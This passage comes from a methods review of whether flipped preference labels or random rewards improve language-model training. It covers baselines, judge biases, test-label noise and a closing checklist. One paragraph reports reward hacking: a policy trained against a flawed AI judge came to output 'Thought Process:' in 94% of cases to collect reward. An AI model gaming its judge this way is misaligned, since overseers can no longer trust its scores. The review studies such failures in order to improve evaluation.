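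A method can look better than it is when compared with an undertrained model. In Luo and colleagues' tuning runs, an RW-DPO model trained with 20% of labels flipped won 72.7% of comparisons with one-epoch DPO. At the same flip rate, RW-DPO averaged 53.7% against two-epoch DPO, so most of the apparent gain in the first comparison came from DPO's undertraining.

The opponent can also get worse as the noise increases. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on two further datasets and compared each model with DPO trained on the same labels, flips included. These are the win rates (in %), averaged over three benchmarks:

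| Method and dataset | No added flips | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO, Nectar-60k | 50.0 | 56.5 | 72.3 |
| PLC-DPO, ORPO-mix-40k | 50.9 | 60.5 | 69.5 |
| ROPO, Nectar-60k | 25.9 | 56.5 | 69.3 |
| ROPO, ORPO-mix-40k | 50.3 | 62.0 | 68.7 |

The win rate rises whenever DPO deteriorates faster than the other method, so the steep rise in all four rows doesn't show that either method benefits from wrong labels. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, DPO trained with 30% flips won 34.5% of comparisons with DPO trained on clean labels. A method whose output matched that of clean-label DPO at every noise level would therefore score 50% against DPO with no flips and 65.5% against DPO with 30% flips, although its own output never changed. The table is good evidence that PLC-DPO and ROPO resist noise, which was their purpose. Testing whether noise improves a model requires comparing every run with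 the same baseline model.

Comparing a noisy run with the untrained model is misleading in a similar way. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check gives each answer a reward, usually 1 or 0. In one of these studies, Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, before training. It scored 72.0% after training with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions, and 75.9% after training without flips.

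A stronger claim of regularization comes from El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. They flipped rewards at random while training small models on school mathematics problems, then corrected the rewards for the known flip rates, much as rDPO corrects the preference loss. In the noisiest setting that still showed a large gain, the check rejected 30% of correct answers and accepted 20% of wrong ones. These are the final accuracies (in %):

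| Wrong answers accepted / correct answers rejected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7 | – | 74.3 (no correction needed) |
| 5% / 15% | 60.1 | 70.6 | 71.8 |
| 10% / 20% | 59.8 | 71.0 | 71.2 |
| 20% / 30% | 53.0 | 68.5 | 70.6 |

Llama scored up to 5.3 points higher when trained on noisy rewards with a correction than when trained on clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may act as regularization. The largest gain is about three standard errors on the test set of 1,319 problems, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain it.

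Each setting was run once with a fixed seed, and all three gains are measured against the same clean run, which scored 65.7%. If that run scored low by chance, all three comparisons would show a benefit, so they do not replicate one another. With Qwen, the clean run scored higher than every noisy one. The correction makes the average update equal to the clean update, so any real benefit would have to come from the extra randomness.

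El Mansouri and colleagues also trained without clipping, a common limit on the size of policy updates. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points, as much as the gain in question. Several clean runs with clipping and different learning rates would show whether 65.7% was a fair baseline.

### Judges that favor length or style

Many AI judges tend to prefer longer answers. A simple model of this bias gives the log-odds that a judge prefers one response to another as

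$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = q + bL$$

where $q$ is the difference in quality, $L$ is the difference in length and $b$ is the strength of the bias. If two models write equally well, but one writes longer answers with $bL = 0.5$, it wins 62% of comparisons. A length-controlled win rate comes from fitting a model of this kind to the judge's verdicts and then predicting the win rate at $L = 0$, which is 50% in this example. The adjustment has a cost, because it can remove part of a real gain if the extra length consists of useful detail.

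Label flips could make responses longer or shorter. Preferred responses tend to be longer, so DPO may train a model to write longer responses, and random flips weaken this tendency along with others. A judge that scores longer responses higher would then hide a benefit from flips, while one that penalizes padding could exaggerate it. Reporting the average response length at each flip rate is an easy first check. Cho and colleagues' evaluation plan includes length-controlled win rates where available, but their result tables give a single win rate per benchmark.

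A judge can also share preferences with the method under test. Cho and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both rely mainly on Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, as the judge. Cho and colleagues found that the more strongly this model disagreed with an UltraFeedback label, the more weight PLC-DPO tended to give the reversed label (a rank correlation of 0.56). Both may be detecting the same wrong labels, or both may favor the same style. In the second case, PLC-DPO would move a model towards the judge's preferences and so raise its score.

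Cho and colleagues therefore gave some of the same responses to Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 200 of the 805 prompts from AlpacaEval 2 and all 80 from Vicuna. These are the win rates (in %) of Qwen2.5-7B models against DPO, with no added flips:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, Skywork | AlpacaEval 2, Claude | Vicuna, Skywork | Vicuna, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 61.4 | 56.8 | 76.9 | 61.3 |
| ROPO | 58.9 | 56.5 | 71.9 | 55.0 |
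| γ-PO | 51.4 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 52.5 |

PLC-DPO still beats DPO when Claude is the judge, which suggests that the gain is not entirely an artifact of judging with Skywork. But its win rate on Vicuna falls from 26.9 points above 50% to 11.3, and its advantage over ROPO on AlpacaEval 2 nearly disappears. Claude may be a less consistent judge. Random errors with probability $e$ multiply a win rate's distance from 50% by $1-2e$, so an error rate of 29% would produce the drop on Vicuna. Skywork may also overrate the kind of text PLC-DPO produces. The two explanations predict different human judgments, so a human comparison on a few hundred prompts could distinguish them.

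Gupta and Joshi's survey gives more direct evidence that judges react to surface features. In one study, judges accepted wrong answers in response to single symbols or stock openings, such as phrases that introduce a chain of reasoning. The average false positive rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. When a policy was trained against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another study, a policy was trained against a reward model that scores reasoning steps, and rephrasing the policy's responses removed 43% of its reward gain.

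These failures arose mostly where a policy could search for whatever the judge rewarded. DPO trains on fixed pairs without feedback from the evaluation judge, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit that judge. It can still learn a style that the judge happens to favor. Rewriting both responses in the same plain style before judging them would show how much of a win rate depends on presentation.

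Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. One study in the survey found that nine leading AI judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones. If the judges' scores were averaged and every pair had equally correlated errors, that correlation would be about 0.44. A second judge from another model family is still worth having, but ten similar judges do not replace human judgments.

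### Wrong labels in the test set

Preference accuracy depends on labels that may themselves be wrong. Suppose a model ranks a share $a$ of test pairs correctly, and a random share $\eta$ of the test labels is wrong. The model matches a label if both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\,\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,a$$

If a model's true accuracy is $a = 75\%$ and $\eta = 25\%$ of the test labels are flipped at random, its measured accuracy is 62.5%. The factor $1-2\eta$ is then one half, so a true difference of 4 points between two models is measured as 2 points. Because the sampling error hardly changes, detecting the difference takes about four times as many test pairs.

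Random errors in test labels shrink the measured difference in accuracy between two models and can hide it, but they cannot reverse it, apart from sampling error. In Luo and colleagues' experiment with no added flips, DPO ranked 66.7% of test pairs correctly and PLC-DPO 64.0%. Skywork disagreed with 22.9% of the UltraFeedback labels. If that share of the labels were wrong at random, the true accuracies would be 80.8% and 75.8%, a gap of 5.0 points instead of 2.7. Random errors in the test labels therefore cannot explain why PLC-DPO appears less accurate.

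A bias shared by the training and test labels can make the worse of two models score higher. Suppose 800 of 1,000 test pairs are labeled correctly, and in the other 200 the annotators chose a longer but worse response. Model A has learned the annotators' bias towards length, and model B has mostly avoided it. Both rank 80% of the 800 correctly labeled pairs correctly. On the other 200, A picks the better response in 20 pairs and B does so in 120. A therefore scores 82% against the test labels and B scores 72%, although their true accuracies are 66% and 76%.

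| Model | Matches the labels | Picks the better response |
|---|---|---|
| A (learned the bias) | 640 + 180 = 82% | 640 + 20 = 66% |
| B (mostly avoided it) | 640 + 80 = 72% | 640 + 120 = 76% |

B is ten points better than A but looks ten points worse. If B's text also wins more comparisons, accuracy and text quality seem to conflict even though both have improved. Something like this happened in Wang, Zheng and colleagues' earlier work on reward models, where the ordinary model's advantage on the original labels disappeared when GPT-4 supplied the labels.

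Such a reversal would not by itself favor random flips. They weaken both the length bias and the correct preferences, so there is no particular reason to expect them to make a model more like B. Researchers can test for a reversal by having people or a trusted judge relabel a sample of test pairs without seeing the original labels, then reporting accuracy against both sets of labels. Relabeling is most informative for pairs on which the two models disagree.

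An experimenter can also create test noise by accident. If the flips happen before the data are split into training and test sets, the test labels contain the same share of errors as the training labels. A model with a true accuracy of 70% then scores 62% at a flip rate of 20%, even if the flips did not harm it. Its win rate stays the same, so accuracy seems to fall while the quality of the text does not. Splitting the data first and flipping only the training labels avoids this.

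Clean labels can also leak into a noisy-label experiment through tuning. In their simulations, Luo and colleagues chose every method's settings on a fifth of the comparisons, with the flips removed. This treats the methods equally, but a developer with only noisy labels would not have those clean ones. Anyone claiming that a model learned better from noisy data should count any clean labels used to choose its settings or final checkpoint.

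### When random rewards raised mathematics scores

The best-studied gain from uninformative training signals comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Random rewards raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

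A random reward resembles a preference dataset with half of its labels flipped, since neither contains information about quality. The reward is as likely to be above the group's average for a wrong answer as for a right one, so the training updates should cancel out. Researchers have since proposed several competing explanations for the gain.

Shao and colleagues traced the gain from random rewards to clipping, which stops GRPO from changing a token's probability by more than a set factor in one round. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts with a probability of 10% stops receiving upward pushes at 12% and downward pushes at 8%. A token that starts at 90% can't reach its upper limit of 108%, so only its downward pushes are stopped, at 72%. Random pushes therefore tend to strengthen what the model already does most often.

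Qwen models, for example, tend to reason by writing computer code without running it. When they were trained with uninformative rewards, the share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%. If that style suits the problems, accuracy rises even though the reward doesn't indicate which answers are correct. The same training often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2, which have different reasoning habits.

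*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gain to contamination: the test problems were already in the model's training data. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* then tests the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

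Part of the gain may also come from underestimating the model's accuracy before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including the one on random rewards. Most reported an accuracy for the untrained model that was well below official or standardized results. Some trained models scored lower than the models they started from did when evaluated correctly. Better answer formats, sampling temperatures and length limits could have produced much of the improvement without training.

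*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of clipping. It finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over possible continuations. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper also reports gains outside the Qwen family and attributes them to model strength. A stronger model writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

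The latest follow-up, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), complicates all of these accounts. Mao, Yu and colleagues trained successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 with random rewards and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. One checkpoint, taken early in a late pretraining stage that used more selective data, scored 13.5% before this training and gained an average of 26.8 points. Memorized test answers cannot explain this gain because the problems were new.

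The eight runs behind this average had very uneven results. Four ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged between 8% and 17%, close to where they started. Across twelve checkpoints from this stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8 points, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on the same stored answers and random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more on average, so answer quality cannot be the whole explanation. With answers from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained an average of 4.5 points over 16 runs. One run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. Reporting only the best run would make random rewards look far more beneficial than they usually were.

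Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct if no training or selection decision uses the correct answers. Picking the best of 16 runs by test accuracy breaks this condition, because the test answers then determine which model counts as the result. Picking the best flip rate or checkpoint by its final win rate breaks it too.

They also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction seems to make the model use abilities it already has, and some random updates then make those abilities more reliable.

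The mechanism is still unknown, but the case suggests that a run with 50% of labels flipped would be a useful control in preference experiments. Any gain in that run would have to come from the training procedure, the choice of texts or chance. PPO also uses clipping, which could favor the model's existing habits, but plain DPO does not, and its average loss at this flip rate is smallest at a margin of zero. In Gao, Alon and Metzler's experiments, the model trained with 50% of labels flipped lost to the untrained model more often than it won, so random labels produced no improvement there.

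### A checklist for a claimed benefit

Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies of noisy rewards report several seeds, include a random-reward baseline, use more than one model family, and evaluate on problems newer than the model. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. The checks below adapt their advice to preference labels. After these checks, the β sweep and the best-of-n comparison described earlier can show what kind of benefit remains.

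| Check | Result if flips help | Result that points to another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the best flip rate with new flips, seeds and prompts | The gain keeps most of its size | The gain shrinks towards zero |
| Test several flip rates from 0% to 50% | Neighboring rates also show gains | One rate stands out between two poor ones |
| Tune the learning rate, β and training length on clean labels | The clean run stays behind | The clean run catches up |
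| Use the same opponent at every flip rate | The win rate still rises | The rise disappears |
| Train with 50% of labels flipped | The gain is gone | The gain is about as large as at lower rates |
| Control for length and add a judge from another family, with people judging a sample | The judges agree on the gain | Only the original judge sees a gain |
| Relabel test pairs independently | Any loss of accuracy appears with both sets of labels | Accuracy falls only on the original labels |
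| Repeat with another model family and dataset | The gain reappears | The gain is specific to one model or dataset |
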